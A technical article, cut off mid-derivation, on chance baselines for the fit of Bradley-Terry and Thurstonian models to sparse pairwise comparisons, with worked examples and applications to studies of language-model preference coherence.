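# Chance baselines for the fit of Thurstonian and Bradley-Terry models to sparse pairwise comparisons

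## Pairwise comparison models and the ways their fit is measured

In a pairwise comparison, a judge chooses between two items, such as the better of two essays, the heavier of two weights, or the more welcome of two events. Statistical models use many such choices to give each item a score, and the scores rank the items. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, described a way to place handwriting samples, children's drawings or opinions on a numerical scale. At about the same time, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a closely related model for ranking chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom the model is now named, rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists uses ranging from wine tasting and journal citations to school assessment and the development of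 large language models.

Since 2025, researchers have also fitted these models to choices made by language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between outcomes such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and took the quality of the fit as a measure of how coherent the preferences were. Preferences are coherent in this sense if they cover every pair and never form a cycle. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) interprets fit the same way for 144 scenarios about schooling. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) uses fit as a preliminary check, and all 28 of its fitted rankings pass a threshold of 0.85 for accuracy on held-out choices.

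A fit score like 0.85 is evidence of coherence only if incoherent choices would have scored lower. How much lower depends on the number of items, which pairs the judge saw, and how often the judge saw each pair.

### Items, pairs and responses

In a comparison graph, each point is an item, and a line joins two items if the judge compared them. For example, a graph of five items might be a square with corners A, B, C and D, in that order, plus a fifth point, E, joined only to D. This graph contains five of the ten possible pairs. The judge never compared A with C, so a model's estimate of how they compare has to come from their comparisons with B and D.

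A graph is sparse when most pairs are missing. Large studies nearly always have sparse graphs, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of items. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the graph must still be connected. If it splits into two pieces, the data can't rank the items in one piece against those in the other.

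A pair is one line of the graph, and a response is one answer to the question that line represents. Twenty responses on each of five pairs make 100 responses but still only five pairs. Asking about A and B another thousand times gives a more precise estimate of how often the judge picks A over B, but it does not add a new place where the judge's choices could contradict a ranking. Such contradictions can occur only among pairs that form a loop, as the four sides of the square do. The line from D to E is not part of a loop, so no answers about D and E can contradict the rest.

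### The two models

The Bradley-Terry model gives each item i a score λi and sets the log-odds of choosing i over j equal to the difference of the scores:

ln [ P(i over j) / P(j over i) ] = λi − λj

If πi = exp(λi) is the strength of item i, the Bradley-Terry model becomes P(i over j) = πi / (πi + πj). An item three times as strong as its opponent has a 3/4 probability of winning. Adding a constant to every score changes no probability, so n items have n − 1 free scores. The scale is already fixed, because a gap of 1 between scores always means odds of about 2.7 to 1. The n − 1 free scores must account for up to n(n−1)/2 pair probabilities, which is why a good fit is informative when every pair has been compared.

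Thurstone's model starts from fluctuation. Each item x has a utility that varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μx and variance σx². The judge draws a value for each of the two items and picks the higher. If the two draws are independent, as Mazeika and colleagues assume, then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

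The variances may be equal or may differ by item. In the equal-variance version, Thurstone's "Case V", the common variance only sets the unit. Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, fix it at one half, which reduces the formula to Φ(μx − μy) and leaves n − 1 free means. With item-specific variances, the n means and n variances give 2n − 2 free parameters, because the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Thurstone counted the same number of unknowns and noted that such a scale needs at least four items even when the judge compares every pair.

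Hamilton and colleagues report that the logistic and normal curves usually give very similar fits, so switching between them changes a chance baseline little. Letting the variances differ by item changes it more, because this doubles the number of free parameters and allows the model to fit more of the noise in the data.

Both models are usually fitted by maximum likelihood, which finds the scores that make the observed responses most probable. Tsukida and Gupta recommend this method partly because it can handle unanimous pairs, on which the older least-squares approach fails. But if an item wins every response it takes part in, its maximum-likelihood score is infinite. Fang and colleagues cite Lester Ford's 1957 proof that the scores are all finite exactly when, for every split of the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. A decisive judge and a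 sparse graph can easily violate this condition. Analysts then add a penalty on large scores, or a fraction of an invented response, and the reported log-likelihood depends slightly on that choice.

### Log-likelihood, accuracy and variance explained, worked by hand

Suppose the judge gives 20 responses on each line of the five-item graph. The last column of the table lists the probabilities from the Bradley-Terry fit.

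| Pair | Responses for the first item | Observed share | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 15 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| C over B | 9 of 20 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| C over D | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| A over D | 13 of 20 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| D over E | 16 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A reader can check this fit by hand, because at the maximum of the likelihood every item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A and C each won 28 of 40 responses against the same two opponents, so they must have equal scores. Strengths of 48, 32, 48, 12 and 3 for A to E meet the condition for every item. For example, A's expected number of wins is 20 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.8 = 28.

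The log-likelihood adds up, over all responses, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer actually received. Here 24 responses had probability 0.6, 16 had 0.4, 48 had 0.8 and 12 had 0.2:

24 ln 0.6 + 16 ln 0.4 + 48 ln 0.8 + 12 ln 0.2 = −56.9

Dividing by the number of responses and dropping the minus sign gives the cross-entropy, 0.569 per response. Lower is better. A constant prediction of one half gives ln 2 = 0.693 per response whatever the data, so 0.693 is the natural upper reference point. The lower reference point is 0.519, the cross-entropy on these responses of a model with a separate free probability for each pair, set to the observed share. It is above zero because the judge did not answer the same question the same way every time.

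Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model's favorite, the item with a fitted probability above 0.5, matches the judge's favorite, the item with the majority of responses. They match on four of the five pairs, or 80%. The exception is C against B, where the judge chose B 11 times and C 9 times. Counting single responses instead of pairs gives 72 of 100, so anyone reporting accuracy needs to state which count they used. The ranking A, B, C, D, E would match all five majorities, but maximum likelihood does not select it because a narrow miss on one pair lowers the likelihood less than poor probabilities on several.

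Variance explained compares the squared errors of the fitted probabilities with the squared distances of the observed shares from a reference value. One half is the sensible reference because the order of the items in a pair is arbitrary. The errors are 0.15 on four pairs and zero on the fifth, so their squares sum to 0.09. The squared distances from one half sum to 0.38, so variance explained is 1 − 0.09/0.38 = 0.76.

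The score depends heavily on the reference value. The same fit would score 0.94 if it were measured from zero instead of one half, with each pair counted in both directions. A statistic of this kind appears in the Personality Project's *Thurstone Case V scaling*, the manual page for a function in the statistical language R, where its author, William Revelle, included a warning. Revelle generated 100 random rankings of five items, converted them to choices and scaled them, and the goodness of fit came out "practically perfect, even though the data are meaningless". Random rankings put every observed share near one half, and a fitted model puts every prediction there too, so the errors are small and look negligible when divided by the square of one half.

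All the figures calculated above are in-sample, meaning that the model was scored on the same responses it was fitted to. Held-out figures come from responses or pairs that the analyst excluded from the fit. Holding out some of the responses on a pair and fitting to the rest tests whether the judge gives consistent answers to the same question. Holding out whole pairs is a harder test, because the model has only indirect evidence about the choices it must predict. Mazeika and colleagues report accuracy on held-out pairs.

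### What moves the numbers besides coherence

Without the line between A and D, the five-item graph has four pairs and no loops, and there are four free scores. The Bradley-Terry model can then reproduce any observed shares exactly, or as closely as one likes if a pair is unanimous. Variance explained is 1 and accuracy is 100% on every pair that is not a tie, whether the responses come from a thoughtful judge or from coin flips. The more pairs a real study has per free score, the further it is from this extreme. *How AI Systems Think About Education* collected ten responses for each of the 10,296 pairs of its 144 scenarios, which gives 72 pairs per free mean. A sparse design may have a quarter of that, which makes the same in-sample accuracy weaker evidence.

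A judge's decisiveness affects the cross-entropy independently of coherence. If a judge follows a Bradley-Terry model exactly but splits 60–40 on every pair asked, even the true probabilities give a cross-entropy of 0.673 per response. The five-item data above give only 0.569, even though no set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces them, because the judge was more certain of most answers.

Measured fit also depends on the number of responses per pair. With one response, every observed share is 0 or 1, and even a model with perfectly correct probabilities leaves most of the variance unexplained if the judge is hesitant. With 20 responses the shares are steadier, but a judge who chooses at random splits exactly 10–10 on only about 18% of pairs. On the other 82%, the chance majority is scored as a preference to be predicted. The choice of pairs also affects fit, because near-ties are harder to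 predict than lopsided contests, and some studies, including *Utility Engineering*, deliberately seek out near-ties.

The main design of *Utility Engineering* is a good worked example because later studies have borrowed its method. It has 500 outcomes, which allow 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues compared 8,965 of these pairs, about 7%, so each outcome was compared with about 36 others on average. They asked each question 20 times, ten times in each order, for a total of 179,300 responses. An equal-variance model has 499 free parameters on this design, or about 18 compared pairs per parameter. The study used a model with item-specific variances, which has 1,000 parameters, of which 998 are free.

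Language models that lack a clear preference between two outcomes often choose the option labeled "A" (or the one labeled "B") regardless of which outcome it is. Averaging over both orders turns this pattern into an exact 10–10 tie, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference. Exact ties can therefore be more common in such data than among coin flips.

Mazeika and colleagues also argue that random choices are extremely unlikely to fit well over a large set of outcomes, because approximate transitivity would rarely arise by chance. In support, they report 50.3% held-out accuracy for coin flips, against 92.0% for the language model GPT-4o. The argument fails on a graph without loops. One can calculate whether it holds at 18 pairs per free score, and for which statistic.

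### The fair-coin null

The calculation requires a null model, a rule for generating data that lacks the property under test. In the simplest one, the fair-coin null, every response is an independent coin flip. The analyst keeps the items, the pairs and the number of repeats, replaces each response with a coin flip, runs the same fitting program and records the same statistic. Repeating the simulation many times gives the statistic's average and spread. If earlier responses determined which pairs came next, the simulation must also repeat that selection process.

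On the five-item graph, coin-flip responses would give a variance explained of about 0.8 on average, slightly more than the 0.76 for the worked data, because four free scores can absorb most of the random variation in five pairs. Cross-entropy is much better for distinguishing the two. After fitting, it would still be about 0.67 per response for coin flips, compared with 0.569 for the worked data.

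A null model shows what value a fit statistic reaches when the data lack the property in doubt. Coin-flip responses have neither consistency nor order, so if a judge's data fit clearly better than coin flips, the judge's answers depend on the options somehow. A judge with firm but circular preferences could pass this test when fit is measured by cross-entropy or on held-out responses to pairs already used in fitting. To test for a ranking, the null has to be as consistent as the real judge and lack only the ranking. One can build such a null by choosing the preferred option in each pair at random once and having all 20 responses to that pair favor it.

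## Theory: the log-likelihood and variance explained that coin flips reach

On the five-item graph, coin-flip responses gave a variance explained of about 0.8, which is the number of free scores (four) divided by the number of compared pairs (five). The same division gives the baseline for any connected comparison graph. A similar count gives a baseline for the log-likelihood, but it requires more assumptions.

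### The share of noise that scores absorb

Each pair's value is its observed share minus one half, so a data set with m compared pairs is a point in a space of m dimensions. Scores can reproduce the point exactly only if every pair's value is the difference between its two items' scores. Since n items have n − 1 free scores, the points that scores can reproduce form a subspace of n − 1 dimensions. *Evaluating Visual Properties via Robust HodgeRank* (2014) expresses this count as the rank of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that records which items the judge compared. The rank is n − 1 when the graph is connected.

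Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, used this geometry to build a ranking method that later papers call HodgeRank. It chooses the scores whose differences are closest to the pair values in squared distance. The fitted values are the projection of the data onto the subspace. The remainder is perpendicular to the subspace and consists entirely of cycles, in which no item comes out ahead. Jiang and colleagues treat the size of the remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, because the larger it is, the more of the data consists of cycles that no set of scores can account for.

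*Friend-Based Ranking in Practice* (2021) divides the remainder by the total variation to get a fit statistic it calls the cycle ratio, which is one minus the variance explained. *The Network HHD* (2020) splits the log-odds of each pair in the same way and uses the size of the cyclic part to measure intransitivity.

To read such a statistic, one needs to know what noise would give. Suppose the pair values are independent noise with mean zero and the same variance σ² on every pair. The expected total of their squares is mσ². Noise of this kind favors no direction in the space, so each dimension receives σ² on average, and the n − 1 dimensions of the subspace receive (n − 1)σ². The expected variance explained is therefore

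h = (n − 1)σ² / mσ² = (n − 1)/m

This formula for the fitted share is exact for coin flips with the same number of responses on every pair, apart from the negligible chance that every pair is tied. It also holds with little error for a Bradley-Terry fit. When scores are close together, the logistic curve is nearly straight, with P(i over j) ≈ 1/2 + (λi − λj)/4, so maximum likelihood gives nearly the same fit as least squares.

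Pairs with more responses have less noisy shares, so the equal-variance assumption fails when the number of responses varies across pairs. Weighting each squared error by its pair's number of responses corrects for this, and the weighted variance explained again averages h. Without weights, the baseline depends on where the noisier pairs lie in the graph.

The shape of the graph does not affect h, but it strongly affects the accuracy of the scores. *Analysis of Crowdsourced Sampling Strategies for HodgeRank with Sparse Random Graphs* (2015) shows that noise disturbs the scores least when the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian is large. If 500 items are arranged in a circle and each is compared with its 18 nearest neighbors on either side, this eigenvalue is about 0.33. If each item is instead compared with 36 randomly chosen items, it is about 24. Both designs have 9,000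 pairs and a fitted share of 5.5%, but the variance of the least certain contrast between items is about 70 times as large in the circular one.

### Three designs

The table applies the formula to the main worked example, to the 144 education scenarios with every pair compared, and to a small sparse study. The standard deviations assume normal noise. The last column applies the usual adjustment for free parameters, 1 − (1 − 0.70)/(1 − h), to a reported variance explained of 0.70.

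| Items | Pairs | Fitted share h | Standard deviation under noise | 0.70 after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8,965 | 5.6% | 0.3 points | 0.68 |
| 144 | 10,296 | 1.4% | 0.2 points | 0.70 |
| 20 | 30 | 63% | 12 points | 0.18 |

In the two large designs, coin flips could not plausibly produce 0.70. In the small one, 0.70 is only about half a standard deviation above the chance average, so it is no evidence against coin flips. Twenty items would have been enough if the judge had compared all 190 pairs, because the fitted share on a complete graph is 2/n, which would have made h 10%.

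The variance explained by least squares can also fall short of 1 when the items are in perfect order. *Friend-Based Ranking in Practice* gives an example of three such items whose cycle ratio is 1/9, not zero. Every pair has the value 1, but scores that put the first item 1 above the second and the second 1 above the third predict that the first beats the third by 2. With n items in perfect order and every pair compared, the variance explained is 2(n + 1)/(3n), which falls toward two-thirds as n grows. With 144 or 500 items, a HodgeRank fit of 0.67 to unanimous choices on every pair could therefore come from a flawless ranking. A Bradley-Terry fit avoids this problem because its curve flattens near 0 and 1.

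On the 500-item design, the other 94.4% of coin-flip variation is in loops, of which m − n + 1, or 8,466, are independent. A search for circular triples, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, would miss some of the inconsistency. Jiang and colleagues show that checking triangles is enough when the judge has compared every pair, because data that are consistent on every triangle are then consistent everywhere. When pairs are missing, a longer loop can be inconsistent even if every triangle is consistent. A random graph of this size has only about 7,700 triangles, fewer than its independent loops.

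### The log-likelihood gain from fitting coin flips

The natural baseline for the log-likelihood is a model that gives every response a probability of one half. If this model is true, Wilks's theorem implies that twice the log-likelihood gain from fitting scores for n items approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, one for each free score. The mean of a chi-squared distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so each free score adds half a nat on average (a nat is the unit of log-likelihood under natural logarithms). For 500 items, the expected gain is 499/2, or about 250 nats, with a standard deviation of about 16.

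The fitted share explains where the half nat comes from. Suppose that a pair's observed share is 1/2 + e and its fitted probability is 1/2 + δ, with both e and δ small. The gain per response on that pair is approximately

4δe − 2δ²

Because the fit is a projection, δe and δ² have the same average over the pairs, so the average gain per response is twice the average δ². With k responses per pair, the variance of a coin-flip share is 1/(4k), and the scores explain a fraction h of it. The average δ² is therefore h/(4k), and the average gain per response is h/(2k). Multiplying by the mk responses gives (n − 1)/2 again.

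With one response on each of the 8,965 pairs, the gain is 0.028 nats per response, and the in-sample cross-entropy drops from 0.693 to 0.665. With 20 responses per pair, the total gain is still 250 nats, but spread over 179,300 responses it is only 0.0014 nats per response, and the cross-entropy is 0.692.

On held-out coin flips, the gain turns into a loss of about the same size. If the judge flips fresh coins for the same pairs, e is unrelated to δ, so the first term averages zero and −2δ² remains. The held-out cross-entropy is 0.721 with one response per pair and 0.695 with 20, both slightly worse than predicting one half for every pair. The loss is a little larger on pairs that the fit never used, because no response on the pair itself helped to limit the difference between the two scores.

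With 20 responses per pair, almost any regularity beats the coin-flip log-likelihood. A judge whose choices follow a ranking so weakly that the typical pair splits 51–49 would add about 36 nats to the expected gain, more than two standard deviations. A significant likelihood-ratio test on such a design rules out pure coin flips, but the preferences behind it could be far too weak to matter.

### Consistent answers without a ranking

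Wilks's theorem assumes that the 20 responses to a pair are independent, but with fixed random preferences they are identical. The best-fitting scores are then the same as for a single response per pair, and every term of the log-likelihood is multiplied by 20. The gain is therefore about 5,000 nats instead of 250, although the data contain no ranking.

| Data on 500 items and 8,965 pairs | Total gain (nats) | In-sample cross-entropy | Cross-entropy on new responses, same pairs | Variance explained |
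|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips, 1 response per pair | 250 | 0.665 | 0.721 | 5.6% |
| Coin flips, 20 responses per pair | 250 | 0.692 | 0.695 | 5.6% |
| Fixed random preferences, 20 responses per pair | 5,000 | 0.665 | 0.665 | 5.6% |

The last row matters most for language models, which often answer the same question the same way. The lack of a ranking shows up on held-out pairs, where the cross-entropy is about 0.72, but not in new responses to the same pairs.

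Between the two extremes, the expected gain is (n − 1)/2 multiplied by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two responses to the same pair. With 20 responses per pair and ρ = 0.5, it is about 2,600 nats. Comparing this gain with a chi-squared distribution would greatly overstate the evidence for a ranking. The variance explained stays at h for every ρ, because agreement between responses makes the pair values larger without aligning them with the subspace of score differences. It is therefore the safer statistic when nobody knows how consistent a judge without a ranking would be.

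### How far Wilks's theorem reaches

Even with independent responses, the chi-squared approximation needs justification here. Wilks proved it for a fixed number of parameters and a growing amount of data. In a comparison study, each new item adds a score to estimate, so the number of parameters grows with the data. Fang and colleagues warn that classical large-sample theory does not directly apply in this setting.

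The chi-squared approximation still holds when comparisons are dense. In *Likelihood ratio tests in random graph models with increasing dimensions*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2023) studied Bradley-Terry models in which the number of items goes to infinity. They subtracted the number of tested scores r from twice the log-likelihood gain, divided by √(2r), and proved that the result approaches a standard normal distribution. A chi-squared variable with r degrees of freedom does the same as r grows. The theorem also requires that the spread of the true scores not grow too fast, which coin flips satisfy because their true scores are all equal.

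Yan and colleagues checked the theorem by simulation, with one response on every pair. In one setting, all true scores were equal, which is the fair-coin null. A test with a nominal error rate of 5% rejected this null in 4.6% of simulations with 200 items, 5.4% with 500 and 4.3% with 1,000. The count of n − 1 is therefore reliable for independent coin flips in a study like the one with 144 scenarios.

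However, the proof requires every pair to have at least one response. Yan and colleagues expect a few missing pairs to do little harm, but they leave open the case in which most pairs are missing. In the main worked example, 93% of pairs are missing.

The chi-squared approximation can produce too many small p-values when data are scarce. Sur, Chen and Candès (2017), in *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 coin-flip responses, fitted a logistic regression with 1,200 random predictors, and tested each predictor. The approximation gave p-values below 5% in 11.1% of the tests, and p-values below 0.01% about 16 times as often as it should. Sur and colleagues proved that twice the gain in log-likelihood from adding a predictor follows a chi-squared distribution multiplied by a factor greater than one. The factor depends only on κ, the number of predictors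 divided by the number of responses. In their simulation κ was 0.3 and the factor was about 1.5. Dividing twice the gain by this factor reduced the rate of p-values below 5% to 5.0%. The theorem also covers probit regression, which uses the same normal curve as Thurstone's model.

The Bradley-Terry model is itself a logistic regression. Each item is a predictor, which equals 1 if the item is first in the pair, −1 if it is second, and 0 if it is absent. Nevertheless, the factor from Sur and colleagues does not transfer directly, for two reasons:

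- Their theorem assumes that each response comes with an independent draw of normally distributed predictors, so that every response carries some information about every coefficient. They obtained similar results in simulations with predictors of 1 and −1, but those were dense too. In a comparison graph, a response involves two items and leaves the other 498 predictors at zero.
- The theorem concerns a fixed number of tested coefficients, while the fair-coin null sets all n − 1 score differences to zero at once.

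The warning about κ does still apply. With one response per pair, κ equals the fitted share, which is 0.056 for the main example. With 20 responses per pair, it is 0.0028. The factor approaches one as κ approaches zero. This also explains why the dense case causes no trouble, since κ is at most 2/n on a complete graph and so approaches zero as items are added.

An older adjustment, the Bartlett correction, gives a rough estimate for the sparse graph. Sur and colleagues give its formula for coin-flip data, which uses the leverage of each response, meaning its weight in determining its own fitted value. Summed over all the scores, the formula adds half the sum of the squared leverages to the expected value of twice the gain. In the main example with one response per pair, the leverages average 0.056, and the expected gain rises from 250 to about 256 nats. This shift of 7 nats is a little under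 half a standard deviation, enough to make a nominal 5% test reject coin flips about 11% of the time. With 20 responses per pair, the shift is negligible, at about a third of a nat.

The correction is an approximation. At κ = 0.3, Sur and colleagues found that it still left 7.0% of p-values below 0.05. It should do much better at κ = 0.056 if the leverages are fairly even, but they may not be. A pair that lies on no loop has the largest possible leverage, because nothing else in the data constrains its fitted value.

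### Consistent and finite scores on sparse graphs

More theory exists for the scores than for the likelihood ratio. Han, Xu and Chen (2020), in *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks*, studied graphs that include each pair independently with the same probability. They proved that the largest error in any score goes to zero if this probability is at least of the order (log n)³/n. The theorem covers both the Bradley-Terry model and the equal-variance Thurstonian model. A random graph needs a probability of at least about (log n)/n to be connected, and Fang and colleagues report that later work reached this lower order for the Bradley-Terry model.

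For 500 items, these two expressions correspond to about 240 and 6 opponents per item, and the main example has 36. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the theorems give growth rates without specifying constants. At their threshold, Han and colleagues guarantee an error rate of order 1/log log n, which is still about 0.5 at 500 items. The theorems also require the choice of pairs to be independent of the responses, so they do not cover adaptive selection. Even a consistent estimate of every score does not determine the distribution of the likelihood ratio, so these results support using sparse designs but do not provide a chance baseline for their fit. According to Fang and colleagues, a theory for general, uneven graphs is still an open problem.

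A more practical problem is that the maximum-likelihood scores may not be finite. In the setting of Sur and colleagues, the estimates are finite with high probability as long as there are more than two responses per coefficient. Sparse comparison designs can lack finite scores even with many more responses per coefficient. Yan, Xu and Yang (2011), in *Grouped Sparse Paired Comparisons in the Bradley-Terry Model*, simulated about 100 items in 21 groups. Each item was compared only with the items in its own group and the neighboring ones, which gives at least six pairs per free score. The maximum-likelihood scores did not exist in 12.7% of simulations when all items were equally strong, and in 89.2% when the strongest item was ten times as strong as the weakest. With only five groups, and hence more opponents per item, the scores existed in every simulation in both cases.

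The problem is much worse in the small design of 20 items and 30 pairs, where each item meets three opponents on average. With one coin flip per pair, an item with three opponents has a one-in-four chance of winning or losing every time, so about five of the 20 scores would be infinite without a penalty. Scores can even fit some of these data sets perfectly. With 20 flips per pair the problem practically disappears, because such an item would have to win or lose all 60 of its flips.

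### Variances that coin flips leave undetermined

Mazeika and colleagues used a model in which each outcome has its own variance. The parameter count fails in a more basic way for this model, because no theorem supports the expected gain calculated from it. Counting the model's 998 free parameters would give a chi-squared distribution with 998 degrees of freedom and an expected gain of 499 nats, twice the equal-variance figure.

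Under the fair-coin null, all the means are equal. The predicted probability for items x and y is then

Φ( 0 / √(σx² + σy²) ) = Φ(0) = 1/2

whatever the variances are. Changing a variance from 1 to 100 alters no probability, so even unlimited coin-flip data could not reveal its value. In statistical terms, the variances are unidentified. Wilks's theorem assumes the opposite, namely that the data eventually single out one value for every parameter.

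The fit can be carried out in two steps. The first fixes the variances at any values and fits only the means. This is an ordinary problem with n − 1 free parameters, and coin flips yield about 250 nats on average. The second varies the variances and keeps the values that give the largest gain. That gain is the maximum of a large family of correlated chi-squared variables, one for each choice of variances, and need not follow a chi-squared distribution itself. It is at least the equal-variance gain, because equal variances are one of the choices, and at most the gain of a model with a free probability for every pair, which is about 4,600 nats with 20 responses per pair. These limits are too far apart to serve as a baseline.

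The model can fail to fit the data even when it has more free parameters than there are pairs. Three items compared in a triangle have three means and three variances, of which four parameters are free, and only three pairs. But the item with the higher mean is always the predicted favorite, and the variances change only how strongly it is favored, so the predicted favorites can't form a cycle. When the three observed majorities form one, as they do for a quarter of coin-flip triangles without ties, no choice of parameters reproduces them.

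The same problem affects the variance explained. Dividing 998 by 8,965 gives 11.1%, compared with 5.6% for equal variances, and the true average under coin flips could be above or below 11.1%. This uncertainty is tolerable for the main example if the reported fit is, say, 80%, but not for the design of 20 items and 30 pairs, where the 38 free parameters outnumber the pairs.

The analyst can avoid the count by simulating the fair-coin null and fitting the full model, including the variances, to every simulated data set. These fits need the same starting values, penalties and stopping rule as the fit to the real data. When the means are nearly equal, the likelihood is almost flat in the variances, so these settings can determine the result for coin flips even though they barely matter for data with strong preferences.

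## Theory: how well a ranking matches the random choices it was fitted to

The fitted share gives how much variance a model explains when it is fitted to coin flips. Accuracy has to be calculated separately because it counts narrow and wide margins equally. On the sparsest graphs, a model fitted to coin flips can reach 100% accuracy on those same flips.

### The chance of a perfect match

Suppose the judge gives one response on each of the m compared pairs, and draw each response as an arrow from the winner to the loser. A ranking matches every response if every arrow points from a higher-ranked item to a lower-ranked one. Such a ranking exists exactly when the arrows contain no directed cycle, which is a route that follows the arrows back to its starting point. A choice of arrow directions is called an orientation of the graph, and an orientation with no directed cycle is called acyclic.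 Coin flips make all 2^m orientations equally likely, so the probability that some ranking matches every response is the number of acyclic orientations divided by 2^m.

Richard Stanley proved in 1973 that the number of acyclic orientations is |χ(−1)|. Here χ(q) is the chromatic polynomial, which counts the ways to color the items with q colors so that no compared pair shares a color. In a triangle, the first item can have any of q colors, the second q − 1 and the third q − 2, so χ(q) = q(q − 1)(q − 2) and |χ(−1)| = 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. The other two of the eight orientations are cycles, one in each direction around the triangle.

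| Comparison graph | Chromatic polynomial | Acyclic orientations | Chance of a perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of n items | q(q − 1)^(n−1) | 2^(n−1) of 2^(n−1) | 100% |
| Triangle | q(q − 1)(q − 2) | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| Ring of n items | (q − 1)^n + (−1)^n (q − 1) | 2^n − 2 of 2^n | 99.8% for ten items |
| Five items, every pair | q(q − 1)(q − 2)(q − 3)(q − 4) | 120 of 1,024 | 12% |

A tree has no loops, so some ranking always matches every coin flip on it. A ring has one loop, and no ranking matches the flips only when they all point the same way around it. This happens in just two orientations, so a long ring is a very weak test of a ranking. The five-item graph from the first worked example is a ring of four with one extra line to the fifth item, so 14 × 2 = 28 of its 32 orientations are acyclic, or 88%. Coin flips can still have a good chance of matching a ranking perfectly when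 the graph has several overlapping loops. If eight items each meet three opponents, in the pattern of the corners and edges of a cube, 1,862 of the 4,096 orientations are acyclic, or 45%.

The chance that a ranking matches every random choice is negligible on large, denser graphs. Every acyclic orientation comes from at least one of the n! possible rankings, and each ranking gives only one orientation, so there are at most n! acyclic orientations. For 500 items and 8,965 pairs, the chance is therefore at most 500!/2^8,965, which is less than one in 10^1,500.

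### Infinite scores and zero loss

When a ranking matches every response, no finite scores maximize the likelihood. If the scores follow the ranking with a gap of t between neighbors, every response has a fitted probability of at least 1/(1 + e^−t), so the cross-entropy is at most 0.313 at t = 1 and 0.007 at t = 5. It approaches zero as the gaps grow without limit. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, call this case complete separation. They note that infinite scores are the usual reason a fitting program reaches its iteration limit. The large finite scores it then prints depend on where it stopped.

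Ford's condition for finite scores is that, however the items are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. According to *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022), this is equivalent to the directed graph of wins being strongly connected, which means that one can follow arrows from any item to any other. A connected comparison graph is not enough, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out, because the arrows between two parts of it may all run the same way.

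Partial separation falls between complete separation and strong connection. Some items lie on directed cycles, but the items can be split into two groups so that one group wins every comparison with the other. If the judge flips one coin per pair, the five-item graph can produce either kind of separation. In 28 of the 32 outcomes, separation is complete and the cross-entropy is zero. In the other four, the square forms a directed cycle. Its four items get equal scores, so each of its four responses has a fitted probability of one half, while the response on D and E has a fitted probability of 1. The cross-entropy is then 4 ln 2 / 5 = 0.555.

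The cross-entropy averages 0.069 over all 32 outcomes. The rule of half a nat for each of the four free scores predicts 0.293, so it is too inaccurate to use on a graph with a fitted share of 80% and one response per pair.

Butler and Whelan give a simple way to find which fitted probabilities are 0 or 1. For each two items, the analyst looks for routes along the arrows in both directions:

- If routes run both ways, the fitted probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.
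- If routes run only from the first item to the second, the first is certain to win.
- If there is no route either way, every probability fits the data equally well, and the model has no basis for predicting that pair.

The analyst then removes the responses with a fitted probability of 1 and fits the rest as usual.

Coin flips rarely cause separation in the 500-item design. With 20 flips per pair, all the flips for a given pair favor the same item with probability 2^−19, so the chance that this happens in at least one of the 8,965 pairs is at most 1.7%. Otherwise, each item in every pair wins at least once. Because the comparison graph is connected, the directed graph of wins is then strongly connected, which rules out separation. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) uses this argument to show that finite scores exist when each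 pair has many responses.

Repeats do not help if the judge always gives the same answer to the same question. Whether scores are finite then depends on how many opponents each item has. Han and colleagues prove that finite scores exist with high probability if the number of opponents grows faster than ln n / |ln C|, where n is the number of items and C is the highest probability that any item beats another. For 500 items, this ratio is about 9 if all items are equally strong, and about 620 if C is 0.99. The main design has 36 opponents per item. The theorem concerns growth rates, so these values are not cutoffs, but they show that infinite scores do not indicate random choices. A judge who follows a strict ranking without error produces complete separation on every graph.

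The penalties and invented responses that keep scores finite are forms of regularization. They can have a large effect on the reported loss when each pair has one response. The effect is easy to calculate when the compared pairs form a tree, because the model can then fit each pair separately. With one real response on a pair and half an invented response in each direction, the fitted probability of the real response is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and its cross-entropy is 0.288. Adding a tenth of a response in each direction gives a cross-entropy of 0.087, and adding a whole one gives 0.405, although accuracy is 100% in all three cases.

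A strong penalty on the scores can also lower accuracy. As the penalty grows, the ranking approaches the order of wins minus losses, which gets a comparison wrong whenever an item beat an opponent with a better record. A simulated baseline therefore needs the same penalty as the real fit, especially when each pair has only one response. With 20 responses per pair, a penalty that adds half an artificial response in each direction lowers the fitted probability for an isolated unanimous pair only from 1 to 20.5/21, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.024.

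### In-sample accuracy on denser graphs

On the 500-item design, no ranking comes close to matching every coin flip, but the fitted scores still match more than half, because each response pulls the scores slightly toward itself. To calculate the effect, write the response on a pair as y = +1 or −1, depending on which item won. A least-squares fit gives the pair the fitted value

d = hy + (a weighted sum of the responses on other pairs)

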